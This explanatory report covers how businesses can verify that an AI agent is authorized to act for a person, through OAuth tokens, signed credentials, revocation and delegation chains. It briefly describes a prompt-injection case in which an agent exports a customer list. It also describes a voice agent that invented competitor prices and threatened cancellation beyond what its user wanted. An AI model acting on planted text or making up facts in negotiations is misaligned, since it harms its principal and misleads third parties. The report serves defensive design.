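# How third parties can tell that an AI agent is authorized to speak for a person

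## What a third party has to verify

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, making phone calls or buying things, toward a goal someone has set. Many agents now act for a particular person, the principal, in dealings with a third party, such as a shop, a bank, a clinic or another person's agent. The third party has to decide whether the agent really speaks for the person it names. Businesses face the same problem with human representatives, and have long used letters of authority, passwords and security questions to address it. These checks are less reliable for software, because a program can hold a customer's passwords, recite the account history and speak in the customer's voice.

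Engineers have published several ways of checking. Web services accept access tokens, short-lived strings that stand for a permission. Identity specialists use signed credentials, payment companies have signed records of what a buyer agreed to, and telephone carriers can vouch for the number a call comes from. Different fields developed these methods separately, and only some of the designers had AI agents in mind.

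AI agents that make phone calls are already an ordinary consumer product. Meta's assistant Muse calls restaurants, insurers and cable companies for US subscribers who pay at least $20 a month (Keverenge, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, 2026). Grok Bot waits on hold and negotiates bills from temporary phone numbers, and its terms make the user legally responsible for the call (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026).

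A year earlier, a reporter had to build such an agent by hand, as described in Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025). The reporter's bill had risen by about $15 a month over the summer. With help from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, the reporter spent about an hour cloning their own voice from a radio interview and loading the agent with account details. The agent then called the provider and argued for about five minutes, making up lower rates from competitors and repeatedly threatening to cancel. The representative showed no sign of suspecting software but gave no discount, because the company did not match competitors' prices and the introductory rate had run out. When the agent asked for a transfer to someone who could get the job done, the reporter cut it off, afraid that it might cancel the service.

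This was not a fraud. The account was real, the customer wanted a lower bill, and the agent was working for that customer. But the representative had no way of knowing any of it. Anyone in that position faces six questions, and an answer to one of them settles very little about the rest:

1. Is the caller software?
2. Which software is it, and which company or person (the operator) runs it?
3. Which person is it acting for?
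4. Did that person give it this power?
5. Does this particular act fall within what the person granted?
6. Is the grant still in force?

Some products disclose that the caller is an AI. Google's tool for asking shops about prices will "announce itself as an AI from Google", according to PhoneArena's *Google's "Ask for Me" is ready to call some stores for you*. This announcement also identifies the operator, although any caller could say the same thing. For some calls, neither yes nor no fully answers whether the caller is an AI. Human contractors placed some of the calls that customers had requested through Muse, according to internal posts described in Stanciuc's *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (2026). A restaurant could correctly conclude that such a caller was human and still not be talking to the customer.

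The operator can also be hard to identify. The reporter ran a home-made agent, so the reporter was the operator. But Keverenge notes that Anthropic's Claude places calls through outside services such as AgentPhone. That puts at least two companies between the customer and the business that answers.

Questions 2 and 3 concern authentication, which means checking who or what someone is. On the call, the voice and account details matched the right customer, but they would also have matched if a thief had loaded them into the agent. Questions 4 to 6 concern authorization, which means deciding what an identified party may do, and the representative could judge these only by the agent's manner. Even the reporter does not seem to have settled question 5 in advance. The goal was a lower price, but the agent kept threatening to cancel, and a representative who took the threat literally could have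 closed an account the customer wanted to keep.

The list doesn't cover the invented competitor rates, because a fully authorized agent can still say false things. A representative who wants to know what a competitor charges has to look it up.

### Authenticated delegation

Most of the list fits into a definition that South, Marro and colleagues (2025) gave in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Delegation is a principal's grant of limited power to an agent that remains identifiable as a separate party. For South and colleagues it counts as authenticated when third parties can verify that:

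- (a) the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent;
- (b) it acts on behalf of a specific human user;
- (c) it has the permissions it needs for the specific actions it takes.

The definition has no separate clause for the operator or for time. The paper does address time in the token it goes on to propose. The user signs this token, which carries an expiry date or an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, includes time in the question itself, which is whether this agent may do this for this person now.

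The key phrase in the definition is "third parties can verify". A principal can write limits into an agent's instructions, and a good agent will usually follow them, but the business dealing with the agent can't see those limits or whether the agent follows them. South and colleagues call such limits "one-sided" and give the example of a telemedicine portal. A physician's agent, which can read text but cannot process video, logs in with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a fully capable physician and gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis that leaves out the video and attaches a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had been able to check the agent's limits, it could have asked for a human to review the recording.

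The same paper also requires auditability, meaning that all parties should be able to confirm that nobody has altered the claims and credentials a decision was based on. This matters mostly after the decision has been made.

### Ana's grant

The rest of the text uses an invented example. Ana has a broadband contract and lets her AI agent renegotiate it for a price of no more than $60 a month. The permission lasts until 31 January 2027 and does not let the agent cancel the contract.

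Those terms are the scope of the grant, meaning the acts, resources, amounts and period it covers. If the provider offers $58 on 20 January, the agent may accept, but it may not accept the same offer on 2 February. The grant does not cover a request to close the account on any date. If Ana withdraws the permission on 10 January, that is revocation, and the provider may be unable to tell from the agent's next message that it has happened.

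Ana's words do not settle whether the agent may accept some other offers, such as $55 a month for a year and $70 after that, or $60 plus a charge for a new router. South and colleagues consider plain language too imprecise to enforce on its own, and suggest that a model translate it into machine-readable rules for the user to review. Such rules would help with the monthly price, since software can consistently compare a number with 60, but they would help with the router charge only if someone had thought to include a rule for it.

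Ana also has a reason not to show the provider her terms. A seller who knows that the agent may pay up to $60 has little reason to offer $52. Signed credentials can allow selective disclosure, where the holder reveals only some of the claims, but a provider that cannot see the limit cannot check an offer against it. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle solve this by showing that a number is under the limit without revealing the limit, although a business negotiating by telephone is unlikely to be able to use them.

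### Delegation and impersonation

Ana's agent could approach the provider through delegation or impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one access token for another, distinguishes the two. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it represents Ana. Under impersonation, the agent is "indistinguishable" from Ana within the rights the token covers, so as far as the provider can tell, it is dealing with Ana.

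Impersonation in this sense need not be dishonest. Jones and colleagues treat it as a legitimate design and note that the token can still limit its scope or duration, or allow only a single use. The word also covers a thief who has Ana's password and an agent that passes itself off as a different agent. In a very common case, Ana gives the agent her own username and password, and it logs in as her. She has consented, but the provider still cannot tell that an agent is there. The reporter's cloned voice created the same problem over the telephone.

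When Ana consents by giving the agent her login, the provider knows less than she may realise. Only she and the agent know about her $60 ceiling and her ban on cancelling, while the login lets the agent do anything she can do on the website, including close the account. If the agent closes it, the provider's records will show that Ana did. She may then have trouble proving otherwise, and an honest provider will have trouble telling her complaint from that of a customer who has changed her mind. The law on apparent authority, which can bind a principal to acts she never approved, depends heavily on how things looked to the third party.

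South reports that agents often impersonate their users, and that services commonly log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. Agents that operate a web browser, clicking and typing on the page, are the hardest case, because they bypass the controls that services place on software connections. The whitepaper argues for replacing impersonation with delegation. The change is slow because a borrowed password works on every website today, whereas delegation works only where the third party has built support for it. Websites that block bots also give even a well-behaved agent a reason to pass for a person.

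Telephone products also differ in which number they call from. Google's Call for Me uses the customer's own number, as Keverenge describes, so the number identifies the customer but doesn't show that an agent is calling. A temporary number, like the one Grok Bot uses, won't be mistaken for the customer's, but the business can't match it to the account.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

In many published schemes, an agent that is open about being an agent presents evidence that relies on a digital signature. Signing requires two matched numbers, a private key that Ana's software keeps secret and a public key that she can give to anyone. To sign a message, the software reduces it to a short number, called a fingerprint, that changes if even a comma in the message changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature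 and the public key can run a check that is meant to pass only if the matching private key signed exactly that message.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, shows the arithmetic. Suppose Ana's public key is the pair 3 and 33, her private key is 7, and the fingerprint of her message is 2.

- To sign, her software computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. That is the signature.
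- To check, the provider computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the fingerprint.

If someone changes $60 to $80 in transit, the altered message has a different fingerprint, say 5, and the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private number, 7, from the public numbers, 3 and 33. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and the scheme is safe only if that calculation is too hard to carry out. Newer standards for signed credentials rely largely on other schemes, such as ECDSA and EdDSA, which appear in the *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) from the web standards body W3C. The arithmetic is different, but the private key is still used to sign and the public key to check the signature.

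So far the provider knows that somebody's private key signed the message, but not that the key is Ana's. A certificate is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, signed by an issuer the third party trusts. Web browsers use certificates to open secure pages, and they come with a list of acceptable issuers. The provider would similarly need a genuine copy of the issuer's public key, and some reason to think that the issuer checked Ana's identity carefully. An issuer that accepts any name people type in will give impostors valid certificates.

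A signed credential extends the idea from keys and names to other claims an issuer makes about a subject, such as that Ana is over 18 or that a certain company runs a certain agent. Version 2.0 of the main data format is now a web standard, as Biometric Update reported in *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. A draft of that standard, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), warns, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

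For example, if the reporter's agent had sent the provider a signed message claiming that a competitor charged $20 less, the signature could have passed every check even though the agent had invented the price. Similarly, if Ana's agent signs a message saying that Ana allows it to agree to $60, the signature can show that the agent made this claim, but not that Ana gave it permission.

The provider has its own records of who holds the account, so it needs nobody's signature for that. Ana is the authority on what she permits, and signing can itself be the act of giving permission. Her signature is good evidence of a grant as long as she alone controls the private key and understood what she was signing. If the agent's software holds that key for her, the provider cannot tell a grant that Ana signed from one that the agent wrote for itself.

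## Access tokens that name both the person and the agent

Few people have their own signing key, and OAuth, the usual way to give software limited access to an online account, does not require one. Ana logs in on the provider's website and approves a request, and the provider's software signs a record of what she approved. OAuth is nearly two decades old. Anyone who has connected an app to a calendar without handing over a password has probably used it, as Flanagan notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026).

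OAuth also suits agents because its designers wanted access to continue after the user had gone offline. Ana's agent, for example, may find its best offer while she is asleep. South and colleagues point out that older login systems were mostly designed for a person sitting at a computer.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose Ana's provider lets outside software view and change a customer's plan. Two parts of the provider's system matter here: an authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the accounts. The grant works like this:

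1. The agent opens the provider's login page in Ana's browser. The link includes an identifier for the agent's software and the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in. She types her password on the provider's page, so the agent never receives it.
3. The provider shows a consent screen with the permissions on it, such as "view your plan" and "change your plan". Ana approves.
4. Her browser returns to the agent with a one-time code, and the agent trades this code for an access token.
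5. The agent sends the token to the resource server with each request, for example when it accepts an offer.

The one-time code passes through the browser, where someone might intercept it. Newer versions of OAuth therefore add PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The agent generates a secret and sends only a hash of it with the login request. To collect the token, the agent must send the secret itself along with the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't get the token.

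When the token arrives, the resource server makes four checks:

- **Signature:** did the authorization server issue this token, and is it unaltered?
- **Intended recipient:** is the token meant for this provider? Without this check, another company that received a token from Ana's agent could try using it here.
- **Expiry:** is the token still valid?
- **Scope:** does the token cover this request?

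On 20 January the agent asks to move Ana to the $58 plan, and the token passes all four checks. If the agent then asks to close the account, the scope check fails, as long as the provider treats closing an account as a separate permission. If the provider offers only a single "manage your account" permission, Ana can't let the agent change her plan without also letting it close her account.

Access tokens usually last minutes or hours, which limits the damage if someone steals one. To keep working until Ana's permission ends on 31 January, the agent also holds a refresh token, which it trades for a new access token whenever the old one expires. The provider has to stop these renewals at the end of the month. If Ana withdraws her permission on 10 January, the renewals stop then, but an access token issued a few minutes earlier may keep working until it expires.

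These checks give the provider good evidence that someone with Ana's login approved the access. The provider doesn't have to trust an outsider, because its own server issued the token. However, the token contains nothing about $60 and may contain little about the agent. Many tokens include the software's client ID, but South considers this uninformative as an agent's identity. The same ID may cover every customer who uses the product.

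### Adding the agent to the token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the 2020 standard that distinguishes delegation from impersonation, also lets one token name both the person and the agent. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one representing Ana and one representing itself. The server checks both and decides whether the agent may act for Ana. If so, it returns a new token whose "sub" (subject) field identifies Ana and whose "act" (actor) field identifies the agent.

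A simplified token for Ana's grant might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "provider-login",
  "aud": "provider-accounts",
  "sub": "ana-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "ana-agent-01" },
  "scope": "plan:view plan:change",
  "exp": 1800442800
}
```

"iss" is the issuer and "aud" (audience) is the intended recipient. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 11:00 UTC on 20 January 2027. The signature, not shown here, covers every field, so nobody can substitute a different agent without making the signature invalid.

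Suppose the agent accepts the $58 offer at 10:20. If it had logged in with Ana's password and used her own session, the provider's log would contain something like this:

```
10:20  user=ana-4471  change_plan  58.00
```

With the exchanged token, the log can include the agent:

```
10:20  user=ana-4471  actor=ana-agent-01  change_plan  58.00
```

The "act" field matters most after something has gone wrong. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, imagines an employee's agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because of prompt injection, which is text that someone plants for an agent to read and that the agent follows as if its principal had written it. The logs show a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. An "act" field would not have prevented the export, but with it investigators would have known to look at the agent.

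This works only if the provider's software reads and records the field, and adoption has been slow. More than six years after the standard appeared, Darinor wrote that most agent software was still impersonating its users. Vendors have started to add support. FusionAuth, which sells login software, included token exchange for customers' AI agents in version 1.70, as Cyber Jack reported in *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (2026).

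Even with token exchange, Ana may never see which agent she is authorizing, because the exchange happens between servers after she leaves the consent screen. Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed a fix in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, which adds two parameters to the ordinary OAuth request, according to WorkOS, an identity software company. Ana would see the agent on the consent screen, and the token would identify her, the app and the agent. The proposal expired in February 2026.

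### Three linked tokens

So far Ana has had an account with the provider, and the provider has issued the tokens. That doesn't help when her agent asks a rival company for a better price. South and colleagues propose a framework that could work there too. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one company rely on another to establish who has logged in. When someone uses a "sign in with Google" button, for example, Google is the OpenID Provider, which checks the person's login and issues a signed ID token.

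The framework keeps that token and adds two more:

| Token | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Who Ana is | The OpenID Provider |
| Agent ID token | Which agent this is, and optionally what it can and cannot do | The OpenID Provider |
| Delegation token | What Ana allows, until when, and references to both ID tokens | Ana |

Ana first logs in to her OpenID Provider and registers the agent there, although the company that makes the agent could register it automatically. She then signs the delegation token, which can refer to the two ID tokens by their fingerprints. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where the rival can report what the agent does.

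The paper does not number the checks, but the way the tokens refer to each other suggests an order for the rival company:

1. Check the OpenID Provider's signature on the user ID token.
2. Check its signature on the agent ID token.
3. Check Ana's signature on the delegation token.
4. Compute the fingerprints of both ID tokens and compare them with those in the delegation token.
5. Check that the delegation has not expired and that Ana has not withdrawn it.
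6. Compare the agent's request with the scope.

Without the fingerprint comparison, a different agent could present Ana's delegation token with its own ID token, and every signature would still pass. Scope is checked last because there is little point in reading the limits in a document that might be forged.

All this assumes that the rival trusts the OpenID Provider and that Ana can sign. The paper is inconsistent about her signature. In the main text, the user signs the delegation token to prove that she knowingly granted the permissions, but in an appendix the OpenID Provider issues it. If the provider signs the token, rather than Ana with a key that only she controls, the rival has only the company's statement that she agreed, not her own. That is closer to an ordinary OAuth grant.

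South and colleagues also suggest that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID Providers for their own agents. Customers would hardly notice the change. But the rival would then rely on the agent's operator to establish who Ana is, and perhaps also that she gave permission.

Another drawback is the loss of privacy, because an OpenID Provider can see which companies an agent deals with and build a profile of the agent's user. The paper suggests giving each company a different pseudonym for the same person, though this adds complexity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about what the requests themselves reveal. Someone might tell an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan adds that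 a service can sometimes establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. For example, a company that is only quoting a price may not need Ana's name.

South and colleagues propose the three-token framework but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that it could be tedious to use, because Ana might have to sign in separately for every company her agent approaches. The agent could instead present the delegation token directly, but the company would then be less sure that the token was current.

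### Writing down the $60 limit

A scope in OAuth is traditionally a short label such as "plan:change". This works for a yes-or-no permission but leaves no obvious place for an amount. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows a structured record instead. Ana's might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "broadband_plan",
  "actions": ["change_plan"],
  "max_monthly_price": { "amount": "60.00", "currency": "USD" },
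  "last_day": "2027-01-31"
}
```

The provider can check an offer against this record only if its software supports the "max_monthly_price" field, and another provider may use a different field or none.

Current proposals do little to fill this gap. South and colleagues include spending limits among the restrictions a credential could carry but give no format for them. Kumar's (2026) draft OAuth extension for agents leaves payments and budgets to separate specifications. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that the main industry protocols for connecting agents standardize only coarse scopes.

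Ana may not want the provider to see her $60 limit, and she can enforce it on her own side. Progent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks each action an agent proposes against written conditions. A similar check could block any acceptance above $60, even if the provider had talked the agent into paying $65. But the provider still couldn't see the limit.

#### Why not just tell the agent?

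Instructions to the agent such as "don't pay more than $60 and don't cancel" are simpler to write, but South and colleagues accept them only as guidance, because people interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently in different settings, and two instructions may conflict. An attacker may also trick the model that is supposed to interpret them.

Structured permissions work well for listing resources, such as files, accounts and functions of a website, but poorly for describing an open-ended task like "get me a better deal". They can also become very long, and someone has to rewrite them for each new system. The paper proposes firm, structured limits on resources and natural language for the rest. A manipulated agent may still try to do something harmful, but it cannot use a function that its permissions don't cover.

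This approach suits Ana's ban on cancelling. In a chat with the provider, the agent can threaten to leave, as the reporter's agent did by phone. If its token lacks permission to close the account, the provider can treat the threat as bargaining and leave the account open.

Most people won't write structured rules themselves, so the paper proposes that a model translate their instructions into rules for them to review. In its example, a user allows an agent into the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders.

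Ana's review of the rule is the weak part, because she could easily miss a mistake in it. If the model turned "no more than $60 a month" into a limit on the first bill, the offer of $55 a month for a year and $70 after that would pass. The paper acknowledges that users may overlook such errors and that longer rules are harder to check. It does not test how reliably models translate these instructions, and leaves that to future work.

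### Where OAuth works for agents, and where it struggles

According to the whitepaper that South edited for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, existing OAuth methods are good enough for a fairly large group of uses. They work well when one organization controls the logins and the user is present while the agent works. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to look up a customer, update a project and search the company's documents. The company already runs the login system and sets everyone's permissions. The whitepaper also includes consumers who use AI tools to access their own accounts among the simpler cases. Ana's grant with her existing provider is one of these, at least while she is available to answer questions.

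This is harder when an agent works across organizations. In one of the whitepaper's scenarios, a financial adviser's agent collects a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login system covers all three, and the investment platform has no obvious reason to accept a token from the bank. One draft standard would extend token exchange to this situation, letting the agent trade a token from one organization for a token from another that still identifies the original user and software. The organizations would first have to agree to trust each other's login systems, because sharing a data format doesn't establish that trust.

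Tokens that depend on a login session expire too soon for long unattended tasks, such as setting up a new employee, which can take weeks and involve IT, human resources and the benefits office. The whitepaper recommends giving the agent a lasting identity of its own, but acknowledges that this makes a more valuable target, since a thief could use it across several systems for a long time. It also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. Ana's agent needs to change her plan only once, so a single-use permission would be enough.

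OAuth also assumes that an agent acts for one person at a time. In the whitepaper's example, a finance chief puts an agent in a group chat to answer questions. The agent can see salary data because the finance chief can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. More detailed access rules could help, but no popular protocol supports agents that several people share. Ana would have a similar problem if she held the contract jointly with a flatmate and the provider needed both to agree, because the standard "sub" field has room for only one of them.

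These are illustrative scenarios, and the whitepaper gives no figures on how often such failures happen.

### Approving without reading

A token can show that Ana pressed "approve", but not that she read the screen. Agents make careless approval more likely because they can ask so often. In another scenario from the whitepaper, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget toward whatever gets the most clicks. The agent could make hundreds of changes within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. South calls this consent fatigue and warns that asking for more approvals can make a system less secure.

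One remedy is to ask the user to approve limits instead of individual actions. The analyst could set a total budget and a list of permitted campaigns, and the advertising service would refuse anything outside them. A user could also approve a goal in plain language, such as booking travel for a conference, and let software work out the narrow permissions. This reduces the number of consent screens, but it brings back the risk that software will translate the goal incorrectly, and a user who is tired of consent screens is unlikely to review the resulting rules carefully.

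The whitepaper also suggests allowing routine actions and asking the person to approve only unusual ones. A standard for this already exists, called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). Suppose the provider offers Ana $60 a month plus a charge for a new router. The agent requests approval, and the provider's authorization server sends a message describing the offer to Ana's phone. The agent can do other work until she answers.

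This also helps the provider, because its own server contacts Ana and it does not have to rely on the agent's account of what she said. But someone still has to decide which requests count as unusual. South and colleagues point out that mistakes here either overwhelm the user with questions or let a critical action through unnoticed.

Researchers are trying other ways to reduce the number of questions. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects permissions for an agent's whole proposed plan, and Prudentia, which steers the agent toward plans that need fewer unnecessary approvals. Janus applies a user's standing rules first and passes any request those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. All three systems settle more of the decision in advance. According to the whitepaper, though, broad advance permission conflicts with the principle of least privilege,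 under which software should have only the access its task requires. That access is hard to predict when an agent chooses how to carry out the task.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Ana's provider could run an MCP server that offers "change plan" as a tool, and any compatible agent could connect to it.

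The first version of MCP had no authentication. By October 2025, according to South, its developers had settled on OAuth 2.1, which makes PKCE mandatory. The 2025 versions of MCP made authorization optional for servers, but required any server that used it to reject tokens meant for another recipient.

The version dated 28 July 2026 builds on the same foundation. It refines MCP's use of OAuth and OpenID Connect in six ways, covering discovery, validation and long-lived workflows, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Zhou and Zhang's November survey still described MCP's authorization as OAuth 2.1 with coarse scopes. A token with coarse scopes can show that Ana let the agent change her plan, but showing a $60 limit would require an addition that both sides understood.

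MCP's rules also don't cover connections beyond the MCP server. Suppose Ana's agent connects to a server run by a bill-negotiation company, which then contacts her broadband provider. As of October 2025, MCP had no full standard for the connection between the company and the provider, and companies often built their own methods. The provider might receive anything from a proper delegated token to Ana's password.

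### The IETF's drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has received many proposals for agents. At a meeting of its OAuth working group in June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of which dealt with how delegation should work. Fletcher had used Claude to find and sort the drafts. The group's chair said that existing documents would take priority over all 32, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026).

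People at the meeting disagreed about how much OAuth needs to change. Fletcher wanted a better way to represent delegation than "sub" and "act", and suggested considering the case of a parent acting for a child. Dick Hardt argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. He was developing a separate protocol, AAuth, which already had three deployments. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick repairs to existing systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade.

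Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors revise it. Going by their dates, at least three drafts on authorizing agents were still live after the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, known as IETF 127:

- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine existing OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and identity across organizations. Their draft expires on 7 January 2027.
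- Kumar's draft combines a login and consent step with token exchange, and ties each token to a particular service and to a key that the agent holds. It expires on 3 March 2027.
- A draft on use cases, posted at the IETF in August 2026, sets out what agents need and where OAuth falls short. It proposes no mechanism of its own, and its six months run out in February 2027.

In March, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) announced another draft, which applies existing standards to agents. At the June meeting, Fletcher called it a good start. The first version was due to expire in early September unless revised.

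Flanagan cautions that discussion of a draft in the OAuth group does not amount to acceptance. Even OAuth 2.1, which MCP relies on, was still a draft in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. A proposed charter for the group, open for comment until the end of May, would make agents that act for users an official part of its work, including agents that cross organizational boundaries, according to the IETF's mailing list.

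At IETF 127, as Flanagan recounts, the OAuth group and another working group considered the more basic question of whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. A separate session at the meeting discussed how to trace what agents do for people. Its agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a future group should cover.

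On 3 December, the OAuth group's chair asked members whether to adopt a new document (Shekh-Yusef, *Cal for adoption*, 2026). The document would let an authorization server announce that it accepts only requests backed by a key the software holds, which protects against stolen tokens. It does not deal specifically with agents.

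## Signed credentials and chains of delegation

Access tokens work best at the company that issued them. A rival provider has no record of Ana, and she has never logged in there, so an agent asking it for a better price has to bring evidence the provider can check without knowing her. Signed credentials can supply that evidence. In W3C's Verifiable Credentials, the main format, an issuer signs a statement, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it when the holder presents it. A verifier that already has the issuer's public key can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

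Ana's agent would probably carry two credentials. In the first, a bank or government office states who Ana is. Ana signs the second herself, and it states what the agent may do. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, calls this second kind a delegation grant and keeps it separate from ordinary credentials, because it hands over a power. A simplified one might look like this:

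```
{
  "issuer": "ana-key-1",
  "validUntil": "2027-01-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "ana-agent-key-7",
    "may": ["view_plan", "change_plan"],
    "max_monthly_price_usd": 60
  },
  "credentialStatus": { "list": "status-list-9", "index": 48213 },
  "proof": "(Ana's signature)"
}
```

Ana's signature covers all the other fields. W3C's standard defines the outer ones, such as the issuer, the expiry and where to check for revocation. The fields with Ana's terms, "may" and "max_monthly_price_usd", are not part of any standard, and neither is the price field in her OAuth request.

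### Proving that the credential belongs to this agent

Anyone with a copy of the credential could present it, so the rival must also check that it is dealing with the agent the credential names. It sends the agent a random number. The agent signs that number, together with the rival's name, using the private key that matches "ana-agent-key-7". A thief with only the credential can't produce this signature. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange fails too, because the random number is different each time.

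The agent should have its own key, so that Ana's can stay on her phone. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, gives each agent an operational key pair for requesting credentials and signing presentations.

Language models can't reliably do the arithmetic for signing and verifying credentials, so they call ordinary software to do it. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype with two organizations and two agents in each. Agents from different organizations identified themselves to each other with credentials, which they signed and verified using external tools. By design, the model decided whether to trust the other side, because it can interpret claims written in free text. But a model can be persuaded to trust the wrong party, so a provider would be safer if fixed code rejected bad signatures and expired grants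 before the model saw them.

### Showing only some of the facts

Ana may want to keep her $60 limit private while proving that her agent can change plans. In one common method, SD-JWT, her software attaches a random number to each fact and computes a fingerprint of the two together. Ana signs the list of fingerprints. To reveal a fact, the agent sends it with its random number, and the rival recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every price from $1 to $200 and see which one matched.

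This hides the limit, so the agent needs a zero-knowledge proof to let the rival check an offer against it. BBS+, a more advanced signature scheme, can provide one. When the agent accepts $58, it could prove that its limit is at least $58. It should give such a proof only for an offer it is accepting, because a rival that could also request proofs for $59, $60 and $61 would soon find the limit.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, measured how much time this privacy adds. (This is a different Zhou from the co-author of the access-control survey.) Verifying a selective proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the 0.097 milliseconds for a basic signature, but no customer would notice the delay.

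### Finding out that Ana has changed her mind

The grant ends on the credential's expiry date. If Ana withdraws it early, on 10 January, the credential itself doesn't change, so the rival has to check separately whether it has been revoked. W3C's method is a status list, a long string of zeros and ones with one position per credential. The rival downloads the list and reads position 48,213, where a one means revoked. W3C requires at least 131,072 positions in each list so that the company hosting it can't tell which credential someone is checking. This works only if many people share a list, because if Ana had one to herself, the company would know that every download concerned her.

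Verifiers keep copies of these lists to save time. A rival using a copy from the morning of 10 January won't see that Ana withdrew permission that afternoon. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the identity company ChainIT, sets the maximum age of the copy by risk. A verifier can use an older copy for a small payment to a known payee, but must do a live check for a large or irreversible payment.

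Issuers can also make credentials expire so soon that revocation hardly matters, as is common with access tokens. Prakash (2026) prefers lifetimes under an hour in *AIP*, a protocol for agent identity.

The rival also has to decide what to do when the status service is down. In Saavedra Martinez's design, it refuses the request by default. This is safer for Ana, although she could miss a good offer during an outage.

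### Credentials or access tokens?

Credentials have a privacy advantage over the login-based framework of South and colleagues because the issuer needn't learn where Ana uses them. In that framework, the company that confirms her identity can see where her agent goes. If she uses an SD-JWT credential, the companies she deals with can still compare records and tell that two visitors were the same customer, because the credential carries the same issuer signature and status number every time. BBS+ produces a fresh proof for each visit, but a visible status number would still let companies link the visits.

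With credentials, Ana also doesn't have to depend on one company's login server, but she still needs an issuer that others trust. Many systems use decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which point to a document listing someone's public keys. A DID can show that a key belongs to an identifier, but anyone can create an identifier. Prakash calls the result circular, because the verifier still needs an outside reason to believe that the identifier is Ana's.

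OAuth is far more mature. The current version of the DID standard reached the candidate stage only in March 2026, and the payments company Block abandoned its DID project in late 2024 because people found the wallets awkward to use, according to Prakash. Products for agents are newer still. *AI Identity*, a survey from April 2026, describes a platform from Indicio that issues credentials directly to agents, and MCP-I, a specification that brings such credentials to the Model Context Protocol. Ana's existing provider has little reason to switch from OAuth, but credentials are more useful to companies that share no login system with her.

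### When the agent hires another agent

Ana's agent might pass the bargaining to a specialist agent, which might use a third agent to handle the provider's chat window. The provider is then dealing with software that Ana has never heard of, and needs to trace that software's authority back to her.

In most published designs, each link in the chain may narrow the scope but never widen it. In symbols, scope(n+1) ⊆ scope(n), so link n must allow everything that link n+1 allows. Telephone carriers apply a similar idea to phone numbers, with delegate certificates that cover only part of a company's range.

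This chain passes:

| Link | Grant | Acts | Highest monthly price | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to her agent | View plan, change plan | $60 | 31 January |
| 2 | Her agent to the negotiating agent | View plan, change plan | $58 | 25 January |
| 3 | The negotiating agent to the chat agent | Change plan | $58 | 21 January |

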